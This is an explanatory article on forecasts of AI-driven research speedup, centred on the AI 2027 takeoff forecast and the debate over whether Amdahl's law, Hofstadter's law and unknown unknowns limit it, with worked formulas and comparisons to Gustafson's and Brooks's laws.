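# Amdahl's law, Hofstadter's law and unknown unknowns as limits on forecasts of AI-driven research speedup

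## How forecasts of AI research speedup are built

Forecasts of AI research speedup estimate how much faster AI will improve once AI systems do part, and eventually all, of the research. The idea of a self-improving machine is decades old, but the leading AI companies now use their own models throughout their research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University, notes that some observers see this as evidence that AI research will be fully automated.

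*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the best-known of the very fast forecasts, predicts about a year between the first AI that can do all the coding in AI research and an AI far better than any human at every cognitive task. Critics give three general reasons for thinking such forecasts are too fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the steps that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole process can become. Hofstadter's law is the half-joking observation that a project takes longer than expected even when the planner allows for that. Unknown unknowns are factors missing from the model because the forecaster has not thought of them. Each objection affects a forecast only if it changes a particular quantity in it, so this section describes those quantities first.

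### Software, computing power and the meanings of "faster"

AI progress comes from computing power (compute) and from software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn compute into a capable system. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, attributes roughly two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs.

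Forecasters of research speedup concentrate on software because its feedback loop is short. A better algorithm can be used in the next AI almost immediately, while a better chip design can't be used until factories make the chips. If the loop is strong enough, AI capabilities could rise enormously over months or a few years on much the same hardware. Forecasters call this a software-driven intelligence explosion and the period of rapid improvement "takeoff".

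People measure AI's help to research in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same increase in output. Uplift, the loosest term, is the factor by which AI help raises output, so a figure for uplift needs to specify whose output it means. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does nothing for the other half. Under a standard economic formula, an eightfold rise in code then raises a researcher's whole output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. (Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, partly because AI may write wordier or less useful code.) Research also needs compute for experiments, which doesn't increase just because researchers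 work faster, so software research would go about 1.8 times as fast. On Redwood's split between algorithms and training runs, AI progress as a whole would then go about 1.5 times as fast.

Two stricter measures compare AI help with a change in the workforce. Serial labour acceleration is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. If it is 4, the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having everyone do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the staff would have to grow, with the same mix of skills and knowledge, to match without AI what they achieve with it. Redwood Research treats a given parallel figure as worth much less than the same serial figure, because a larger staff cannot simply divide up work that has to be done in order. Kokotajlo and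 Lifland similarly estimate that making every researcher 30 times faster would multiply the rate of software progress by 7, and that then having 30 times as many researchers would multiply it by only a further 3.

The forecasts themselves run on two other quantities.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with humans alone, with computing power held almost fixed in both cases. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, the multiplier is 5 if one week of work with AI achieves as much as five weeks without post-2024 AI. They assume the work without AI is done by the workforce the leading company would have had if its hiring had continued on trend. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by laying people off.

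Human-only time is how long human researchers would need, without AI help, to get from one capability milestone to the next. The number of researchers and their hardware stay fixed, and they may not train a system with more compute than the starting milestone took.

The calendar time is roughly the human-only time divided by the AI speedup multiplier. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and that slowdown should be counted in the human-only time. A shortage of compute for experiments should be counted as a lower multiplier.

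### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive. Its supporting research includes a takeoff forecast, which assumes that a superhuman coder appears in March 2027, as in the scenario, and estimates how long the remaining steps to superhuman AI would take. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level general AI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

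The forecast has four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, 30 times faster. Using 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.
- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further above the best researcher at the company than the best is above the median one. The gap is twice as large, counted in doublings of the value of the work.
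- Artificial superintelligence has a comparable lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the human-only time for each step using case analysis and simple models. For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, they gave a 15% chance that it takes no time, because the first AI to master all the coding might already have the other skills. They gave a 25% chance that the missing skills need only new training environments, which would take about 2 years of human work, and a 60% chance that they need more compute or new science, which would take about 5 years. Excluding the 15% case, they summarised these estimates as a median of 4 years.

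The 19-year estimate for the next step assumes diminishing returns, where each doubling of the total research effort to date improves AI researchers by the same proportion. Suppose the field needs 10 years' worth of research to build an AI equal to the median researcher at the company, and 5 more to reach the superhuman AI researcher, so total effort grows by half. The gap to the superintelligent AI researcher is twice as wide, so effort must grow by half twice, from 15 years' worth to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75, a difference of about 19 years. A similar calculation for the last step, with a wider gap and more past research, gave a median of 95 years.

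The multipliers rest on thinner evidence. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that coding becomes about 100 times faster, then estimated how much this would speed up a team that still has to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Their list of gains, such as wasting less compute and running smaller experiments, multiplied out to 5.8, and they settled on 5. For the superhuman AI researcher, they tried three methods, which gave 417, 26 and 24, and chose 25. The 417 came from multiplying out a longer list of similar gains, and they rejected it as too high. The 5 came from the same kind of list, which is a reason to treat it as uncertain too, and they called it "just a guess".

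The two largest multipliers, 250 and 2,000, are extrapolated from a small survey of friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The survey was about research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. The median answer implied that a company where everyone had the best researcher's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one where everyone had the median researcher's. Two such jumps multiply to about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A further factor of 8 raises it to 2,000 at artificial superintelligence.

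| Step | Human-only time: median (80% range) | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar time by the formula below | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
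| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

These estimates date from April 2025. In a note of December 2025, the forecasters stressed how heavily the estimates relied on intuitive judgement, and that same month the AI Futures Project replaced them with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) later estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, a level five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They based this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The April 2025 forecast remains the clearest example of the method, and most of the argument about the three limits began with it.

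### How a century of work becomes a year

The medians add up to 118 years of human work. If the multiplier stayed at its starting value throughout each step, that work would take 4/5 + 19/25 + 95/250 years, or a little over 1.9 years. But the AI also improves during each step, so Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a simulation in which the multiplier grows exponentially from one milestone's value to the next.

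They did not print a formula, but a reconstruction comes close to their results. Call the human-only time of a step H, the multiplier at its start m0 and at its end m1, and let r = m1/m0. When a fraction x of the work is complete, the multiplier is m0 × r^x. A thin slice of the work that would take humans H × dx years therefore takes H × dx / (m0 × r^x) years. Adding up the slices from x = 0 to x = 1 gives

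calendar time = (H/m0) × (1 − 1/r) / ln r

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, H/m0 is 4/5 and r is 5, so the time is 0.8 × 0.8/1.609, or 0.40 years. The other two steps come to 0.30 and 0.16 years, in line with the published medians.

The 0.40 is slightly higher than the published 0.3, mostly because it leaves out the 15% chance of no delay. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4, and the formula then gives 0.34. The reconstruction also assumes that the multiplier grows with the share of work completed. If it grew evenly over calendar time instead, the two later steps would take 0.19 and 0.11 years, well below the published figures.

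The three results sum to 0.86 years, or about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the three steps together was longer, at about thirteen months, from March 2027 to April 2028. Each step has a small chance of taking extremely long, which makes the median of the total longer than the sum of the medians. Their 80% range for the arrival of artificial superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They also consulted four professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, who expected a slower start, with a median of 0.55 years for the step to a superhuman AI researcher.

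The step to a superhuman AI researcher accounts for only 4 of the 118 years of human work, but it takes nearly half of the ten months because the multiplier is still low. The final 95 years of work take about eight weeks. The forecast's most startling number, the last multiplier of 2,000, therefore has little effect on the total time. Halving it adds about 17 days, while halving the superhuman coder's multiplier from 5 to 2.5 adds twelve weeks.

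### Where the three objections apply

Within weeks of the forecast, the software engineer Steve Newman combined the main objections in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He used Amdahl's law to challenge the multipliers, since speedups in the hundreds or thousands require nearly every activity in AI research to go faster. He used Hofstadter's law to challenge the human-only times, which are in effect estimates of how long a very complex project will take. Delays that affected work with and without AI equally would cancel out of the multiplier, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in reply. Newman also objected that the model's list of steps leaves out much of what AI research involves, from cleaning data to designing evaluations, and may miss activities that do not exist yet. A reader supplied the phrase "unknown unknowns" for this objection in a comment under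 the post.

These objections affect the forecast in different ways. Halving every multiplier has the same effect as doubling every human-only time, and either would lengthen the ten months to about twenty. The published ranges reflect uncertainty only in the human-only times, because Kokotajlo and Lifland ran out of time to model it in the multipliers. A missing step adds to the total instead of multiplying it, and the amount it adds depends on whether AI can speed it up. A forgotten task that would take humans five years adds about a week if it comes when the multiplier is 250, but one that takes six months however capable the AI is lengthens the ten-month path by more than half.

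## Amdahl's law and what it assumes

Computer designers had to deal with steps that don't speed up long before AI forecasters did. In the 1960s, some expected the next big advances to come from linking many processors to work on one problem. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, argued against this in a three-page conference paper.

Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions computers executed in production went on "data management housekeeping", a share that had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, with each instruction waiting for the one before, so extra processors would not speed it up. On a machine dedicated to one kind of work, the share might fall by half, to 20%, but Amdahl thought it highly improbable that it could fall to a third of its old level. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed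 of a sequential one. If a fifth of a job can't be split among processors, the job takes at least a fifth of its original time, however fast the rest runs. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

Amdahl also estimated that the irregular boundaries and uneven materials of real physical problems would cut a parallel machine's performance by a factor of roughly 3 to 10. He argued too that two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver only about 1.8 times the performance. Those points concern the machines of the time, but the housekeeping argument depends only on proportions, so people now apply it to factories, software teams and AI research. Amdahl conceded that designers of single computers had overcome one bottleneck after another, although at any given time it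 was hard to foresee how.

### The formula

Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the formula that now carries his name takes only a few steps to derive. Let the whole job originally take 1 unit of time. Suppose that a share p of that time went on steps that now run s times as fast. Those steps now take p/s. The remaining steps took 1 − p and still do, so the job now takes (1 − p) + p/s. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

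overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it.

The blogger evnm gives a kitchen example in *Amdahl’s law and agentic coding*. A recipe takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Buying pre-cut vegetables reduces the chopping to one minute, making that step 15 times as fast, but the whole meal still takes 46 minutes instead of 60, which is only 1.3 times as fast. Even eliminating the chopping would raise the overall speedup only to 60/45, or about 1.33.

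The table gives the overall speedup for a few other cases.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share goes 5 times as fast | 30 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.94 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 7.69 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.81 | 23.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

When half the work goes 30 times as fast, the total speedup is 1.94, and making that half infinitely fast would raise it only to 2. Doubling the speed of the other half would raise it from 1.94 to 3.75. Chip designers face the same choice. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, found that tripling a chip's sequential performance can be worthwhile even if it takes nine times the resources, because the rest of the chip sits idle for less time.

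The speedup depends heavily on the share p, so a forecaster has to know how a project's time is divided. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing software projects, Brooks (1975) recommended giving a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. On that schedule, instant coding would make a project only 1.2 times as fast, and instant coding and testing would make it 3 times as fast.

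Forecasters can also use the formula in reverse, to find how much work can stay at human speed for a given overall speedup. Newman, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, disputed progress multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000. Overall speedups of that size require the share of work left at human speed to stay below 4%, 0.4% and 0.05%, which is 96 minutes, just under 10 minutes and 72 seconds of a 40-hour week.

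These allowances are generous because they assume that everything else takes no time. If everything else goes 100 times as fast, a gain of 25 is possible only if no more than about 3% of the work stays at human speed, and a gain of 250 is impossible. But the slow steps may also speed up. A step that goes 10 times as fast can make up 10 times the share of the work before it limits the overall gain by the same amount.

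### What has to be true for the formula to hold

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to people who direct AI agents. It describes Amdahl's law as "just algebra" on the definition of the serial fraction, the part of the work that must run in sequence. The algebra is correct, but whether it gives the right answer for a particular process depends on five assumptions.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job consists of the same tasks before and after the speedup. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, describes a hypothetical chip-design project that takes 20 units of time for producing a design, 10 for coordination and review, and 70 for checking the design. If AI produces the design 20 times as fast, the project takes 81 units instead of 100, a speedup of 1.23. If the engineers can also reuse three quarters of their earlier checks, which adds 4 units of record-keeping,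 the project takes 32.5 units, a speedup of 3.08. Even an infinitely fast design step would have given a speedup of only 1.25 on its own. New tasks can also appear and reduce the speedup, such as checking code for mistakes that a human programmer would not have made.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the output stays the same. It compares two ways of producing one result, so it doesn't account for a cook who uses the spare 14 minutes to make a sauce.

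Amdahl's law uses each task's share of the time before the speedup. Suppose a researcher spent half the week coding, and coding becomes 30 times as fast. For the same work, coding now takes about 3% of the researcher's time. Someone who put that 3% into the formula would conclude that faster coding could never speed up the work by more than about 3%, even though it had already nearly doubled the speed. As some steps get faster, the slow ones take up a growing share of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this happening at the company, where human code review became a new bottleneck as AI increased the amount of code.

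Amdahl's law assumes that the steps do not overlap. If the cook chops while the oven heats for 15 minutes, pre-cut vegetables save no time. Wang makes the same point about engineering, where faster design work has no effect if the finished design was already waiting for a reviewer. When steps overlap, the total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before.

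Overlapping the steps can help too. Amdahl considered giving housekeeping its own processor, to run alongside the main one. If housekeeping is 20% of the work, a main processor four times as fast finishes the other 80% just as housekeeping ends, and the whole job runs five times as fast. If the steps ran one after the other, the job would run only 2.5 times as fast. The limit is five either way, but the overlapping machine reaches it with a much smaller improvement to the main processor.

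Finally, Amdahl's law assumes that a worker can't make up for a slow step by doing more or better work on a fast one. This often fails in a real kitchen, because cutting food into smaller pieces makes it roast faster. A researcher with unlimited programming help could write more careful code and run fewer experiments. In the economic formula that Kwa uses for coding, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When it is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law.

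### Gustafson's reply

John Gustafson made the best-known challenge to Amdahl's conclusion by questioning its assumption of a fixed output. He worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory with a 1,024-processor machine. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) observed that people with a more powerful computer rarely run the same problem faster. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, and the program runs for about as long as before. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while the sequential part, such as loading the program, stays roughly constant.

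Gustafson therefore measured the shares on the parallel machine. Let s′ be the share of its running time that goes on sequential work, and N the number of processors. A single processor would need s′ for the sequential part and (1 − s′) × N for the rest, so

scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N = N + (1 − N) × s′

For a sequential share of 0.8%, the formula gives 1,024 − 1,023 × 0.008, or about 1,016, which is the speedup Sandia reported for a simulation of unstable fluid flow. Two other programs reached 1,020 and 1,021. Putting 0.8% directly into Amdahl's formula would give only 111.

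The two results are consistent because the 0.8% means something different in each. On a single processor, the enlarged fluid problem would take 1,016 times as long, and its sequential part would be about 0.0008% of the total. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives 1,016. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, sets out the general conversion between the two formulas. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that they are identical and that the long dispute came from misunderstanding both. The formulas also agree for the researcher whose coding became 30 times as fast. Coding now takes 3.23% of the time, so Gustafson's formula gives 0.9677 + 0.0323 × 30, which is again 1.94.

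Gustafson's real contribution was therefore the claim that people use extra capacity to take on bigger problems. How much they gain depends on how useful the extra work is. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report from the same month as Gustafson's article, points out that the size of a problem may not grow in proportion to the work. In many three-dimensional simulations, for example, doubling the resolution takes 16 times the work, because there are eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps. A thousandfold increase in work then makes the grid less than six times as fine.

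AI companies already do some work of this kind. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 its AI model Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. The company presents this as work that nobody would otherwise have done. The gain is real, but it doesn't mean the company reached its next AI model four years sooner. A forecast of the time to a fixed milestone is closer to Amdahl's case than to Gustafson's, and extra work shortens that time only if it helps reach the milestone.

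### Diminishing returns and Brooks's law

evnm calls Amdahl's law an expression of diminishing returns. Each further improvement to the same step does save less time than the last, but economists usually mean something else by the term: each additional unit of effort produces less than the one before. The difference matters because diminishing returns need not impose any ceiling.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that in standard growth models, every doubling of the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by the same proportion. If each doubling makes progress 1.41 times as fast, a hundred times as many researchers make it 10 times as fast, and ten thousand times as many make it 100 times as fast. Returns diminish steeply, but enough researchers could still produce any speed, which Trammell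 considers implausible. Under Amdahl's law, if half the work is not sped up, adding researchers to the other half can at most double the overall speed.

Trammell also distinguishes the declining value of adding researchers at the same time from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as a field advances. When ideas get harder to find, the human-only time increases, whereas Amdahl's law limits the multiplier.

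Brooks's law is more pessimistic than either. *The Mythical Man-Month* states it as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though Brooks himself called this an outrageous oversimplification. In Amdahl's formula, extra capacity can be useless but never harmful. Brooks described how new staff create work, because experienced colleagues have to stop and train them, the team has to divide the job up again, and more people have to keep one another informed. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from three people to four doubles the number of pairs from three to six.

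Brooks gives the example of a job planned as 12 months of work for one person and assigned to three people for four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the three experienced programmers spends the third month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. That leaves at least seven person-months of work for five people to do in one month. Dividing up the work again and extra testing add more time, so the project finishes about as late as if nobody had joined.

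AIs added to a research project could need much less training than new human researchers. Trammell notes that new copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of education. Coordination could still be a problem, since a thousand copies that all had to keep in touch with one another would form 499,500 pairs.

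## The dispute over whether Amdahl's law limits automated AI research

Newman and the AI 2027 forecasters accept Amdahl's formula but disagree about whether any part of AI research would still proceed at close to human speed once an AI can do that research.

Newman's argument in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* has three premises:

- AI research consists of many unlike activities.
- Some of these activities will resist automation.
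- Researchers can't find a way around every slow activity.

If all three are true, research can go hundreds of times as fast only if AI speeds up almost everything.

Newman expected the list of activities to grow. Coding, legal analysis and business planning might each need their own training data and their own ways of judging an AI's work, probably with help from experts in those fields. He gave judging subjective work as his example of a step that researchers might be unable to avoid. If nobody can tell which of two AIs is better at a subjective task, rapid progress elsewhere won't do much to improve AI at that task. Newman also said that Amdahl's law often matters even when engineers only want to make a system twice as fast. He described a multiplier of 2,000 as "pricing to perfection", an investors' phrase for a price that makes sense only if everything goes well.

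### How much work has to resist automation

Newman gave a numerical example in the comments under his post. Suppose that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than humans at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little or no help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can speed up by a factor of at most 100.

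The 1% is a minimum. If all 200 activities were the same size, the ten would make up 5% of the work, and research could go at most 20 times as fast. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's human-only times, a 100-fold limit would lengthen the gap between a superhuman coder and artificial superintelligence from ten months to about twenty. A 20-fold limit would lengthen it to about six years, because the last 95 years of human work alone would take almost five years. Newman chose his percentages for illustration, and nobody in the exchange had measured them.

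He was answering a commenter who thought that Amdahl's law might make AI progress faster than forecast. The commenter suggested that AI research may be slow because humans are especially bad at some critical part of it. If AI is good at that part, it might finish much sooner than humans would. In the commenter's example, 199 activities take humans one year each and one takes them 100 years. An AI half as good as humans at some of the 199, but 100 times better at the long one, would finish in two years instead of a century.

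Newman replied that this wrongly assumes a single, highly sequential task delays nearly all of AI research. The commenter's figures also assume that all 200 activities run at the same time. If they ran one after another, humans would need 299 years, and an AI that took twice as long as humans on the 199 short activities would need 399. The commenter was right that AI helps most if it is strongest where humans spend most of their time. But once AI has sped up the long task, the work it can't speed up still limits the overall speedup.

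### Better experiments instead of faster ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of the objection in the forecast. Critics had argued that if a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can go at most ten times as fast.

Their counterexample is an AI that is far better than humans at choosing experiments but worse at running them. Suppose running experiments takes half of the researchers' time and gets no faster. If choosing them takes no time, the team can run twice as many, which appears to be the largest gain Amdahl's law allows. But if the AI's better choices also make each experiment worth three times as much, research goes six times as fast.

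The counterexample works because it drops the assumption that the output stays the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that choosing experiments N times as valuable multiplies progress by N, whatever happens in the rest of the process. They thought N could reach at least 1,000 for an AI near the limits of intelligence, because the best human researchers seem much better at choosing experiments than the median ones, with no sign of levelling off at the top. The figure of 1,000 is a very long extrapolation from a small survey about differences between people.

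Newman objected that the reply treats progress as the product of two factors, the number of experiments and their quality. He argued that research depends on many activities, and that a gain in one won't always make up for a shortfall in another. For example, choosing better experiments doesn't get a dataset cleaned. He also expected AI to be able to run experiments long before it could choose them well.

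Lifland disagreed that the delay would be long. He saw early signs that AI could learn research taste, which he considered a fairly general skill that doesn't depend on mastering many separate activities. But he acknowledged that Newman's objection was more sophisticated than the one the forecast had addressed.

In the forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland also say that running experiments is easier to automate than choosing them, because code is easier to check and there is more of it to train on. The AI in the counterexample has the opposite strengths from those they expected to see first. Their reply therefore refutes the rule that a task taking 10% of the time always limits the speedup to a factor of ten, but it gives much less reason to think that an AI mainly good at coding could escape the limit.

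### An AI with no weak point, by definition

Greenblatt disputed the premise that some activities will resist automation. He argued that under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definitions, a superhuman AI researcher has to outperform the best humans at any task that would otherwise hold up the research, so a company doesn't have one yet if people still have to do some important activity themselves. One of the forecasters replied that such an AI could be slightly worse than humans at a few activities if it did the whole job 30 times faster. Greenblatt agreed, as long as those activities didn't limit the research.

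Speed also matters in Newman's example. If AI is only as good as humans at the ten difficult activities but does them 30 times as fast, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 100 to 3,000.

Greenblatt also compared AI research with pure mathematics, which needs almost no computing power. He imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed. Mathematics also involves many different activities, but the copies could do everything the originals could, so he expected mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times as fast. He concluded that having many different activities doesn't by itself prevent large speedups, and that the serious version of the objection is about compute for experiments.

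The billions of copies may add less than they seem to. Trammell points out that doubling every input to research need not double progress, because two teams may make the same discovery, and the second adds almost nothing. But Greenblatt's comparison doesn't depend much on the number of copies, since each mathematician's speed alone accounts for a factor of 1,000.

Newman accepted the argument from definitions. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, whereas the forecast meant someone who could do nearly everything involved in producing better AI. He withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone and instead questioned how long the milestones would take to reach. He argued that if a superhuman AI researcher has to be that versatile, 1.5 to 10 years of human work is too little to advance from a superhuman coder to one, and that if the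 term covers less, the multiplier is too high.

Greenblatt's logic was right, but a definition doesn't make an AI easier to build. The definition moves the difficulty from the multiplier to the time humans would need without AI, where it changes the forecast less. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher, so ten extra years of human work would add only about one calendar year. Newman would need to find decades of human work missing from this step to push back the forecast for superintelligence as far as a permanent limit of 20 on the multiplier would.

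Greenblatt thought the forecast's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than forecast, with a substantial chance of a much slower one. Newman found this plausible.

### Which activities count as AI research

The remaining disagreement was partly about how broad the researcher's job is. Lifland said the forecast was meant to cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to make AI better at AI research. He preferred to treat data collection separately, which leaves out one of the activities Newman was worried about.

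Greenblatt thought that expertise outside machine learning and software engineering hardly matters for building more capable AI unless it is hard to learn on the job, and that even then it matters mostly for obtaining data from people. Newman had asked whether an AI would need to be a superhuman writer to improve its successors' creative writing. Greenblatt answered that human researchers improve AI writing without being exceptional writers.

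Physical work is harder to fit into the definition. Another commenter pointed out that graphics processors, cables and network links fail during large training runs, and technicians have to replace them by hand. An AI could do the whole job of the best researcher and still have to wait for a technician. Greenblatt expected AI to catch up with humans at nearly everything else at about the same time, except vision and physical tasks.

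Lifland gave a reason to expect fewer gaps in AI's abilities than Newman expected. Short coding tasks are easy to check automatically, which makes it easier to train AI on them. A project that takes a programmer months has many intermediate steps with no clear right answer, much like research. An AI that learns to handle such projects has probably overcome much of what makes research hard to automate.

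That argument supports the view that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is short. It also implies that a superhuman coder is harder to build, as Newman noted, and companies have to build the first one without one to help them.

A full list of the activities in AI research, with the share of work each takes, would help to settle the dispute. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues reported on a workshop that Newman co-organised and Greenblatt attended. They found little research or data on what the work consists of. One small study had divided it into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. They noted that running an AI company also involves raising money, hiring, and buying and managing hardware.

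Even good data might not resolve the dispute in advance. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected slow progress could dismiss rapid automation by saying AI was automating only the tasks easiest to describe and check, while people who expected fast progress could dismiss an apparent obstacle as a temporary problem with software tools. The workshop report also described a possibility that Amdahl's formula doesn't cover, in which progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work as AI takes over the old ones. AI research might then go very fast while people remained essential to it.

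### A company with much slower staff

In a later exchange, a commenter asked Newman to imagine an AI company with the same compute as OpenAI but only 300 researchers, who think and write code 100 times more slowly and are no better than the median American machine learning researcher. This company would presumably make much less progress. If having slower, fewer and less able researchers would hurt progress that much, then having faster, more numerous and more able ones should help a great deal.

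Greenblatt and Lifland developed the idea in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* by imagining three companies with the same total compute but different amounts of time to use it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has expanded rapidly | All at the level of the world's best 100 |
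| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp stands for a real company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as humans, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. He then argued that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should produce at least as large a speedup, and guessed that it would be about 20 times.

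That is close to the forecast's multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, and the assumptions about numbers and speed come largely from AI 2027 as well. The estimate also allows for severe bottlenecks, since a workforce 50 times as fast and 50 times as large, with much better staff, makes research only 20 times as fast.

Greenblatt and Lifland considered several reasons why the two steps might not be equivalent. Adding staff probably helps less as a company grows, so they made the workforce 5 times larger in the first step and 50 times larger in the second. On their assumptions, each increase has about the same effect as making everyone three times as fast.

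Another problem is that a company may already have a good balance of staff and compute. A farmer with 100 times less water would grow much less wheat, but 100 times more water on the same land might add hardly any. Greenblatt doubted that this mattered much. He thought today's balance was unlikely to be special, because the compute available for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years.

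A commenter under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that AI companies had adapted to this growth gradually, whereas SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips per researcher and methods designed for far fewer. Part of SlowCorp's failure would come from the sudden change, and that part is not evidence of how much AutomatedCorp would gain. A company that had always had this many chips per researcher would have automated much more of its experimentation and would probably do better.

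The thought experiment is most useful as a test of consistency. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little needs to explain the difference. The thought experiment is not independent evidence for a factor of 10 or 20, since Greenblatt guessed both. It also does not address Newman's remaining doubt, because all the labour in it speeds up together. In reply to the original version, Newman said he was worried about activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data.

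### From coding 100 times faster to research 5 times faster

However the terms are defined, there is a bottleneck at the start of the forecast, because a superhuman coder does the coding while human scientists still choose most of the experiments and interpret the results. Greenblatt accepted that Newman's objection applied at this stage but was unsure that it would make much difference to the outcome.

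Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed for this bottleneck in their multiplier of 5. They assumed that coding as a whole would be about 100 times as fast, more than the 30 times in the definition, because the company would also have many copies of the AI, all as good as its best programmers.

Under Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of research time, making it 100 times as fast makes research 1.98 times as fast. For research to become 5 times as fast, coding would have to take about 81% of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached their higher figure by assuming that researchers would use cheap, fast coding to change how they run experiments, and they estimated the effect of each change separately.

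| Change | What the company does differently | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible priorities | Temporarily gives most or all of its experiment compute to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Smaller experiments | Redesigns projects to need less compute, and favours research that needs little | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Less waste | Finds bugs before a run and stops a run once the result is clear | 1.2 to 2 times |
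| Fancier experiments | Tests more variables at once and rules out more alternative explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Lack of diversity | Relies on copies of one AI, which share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

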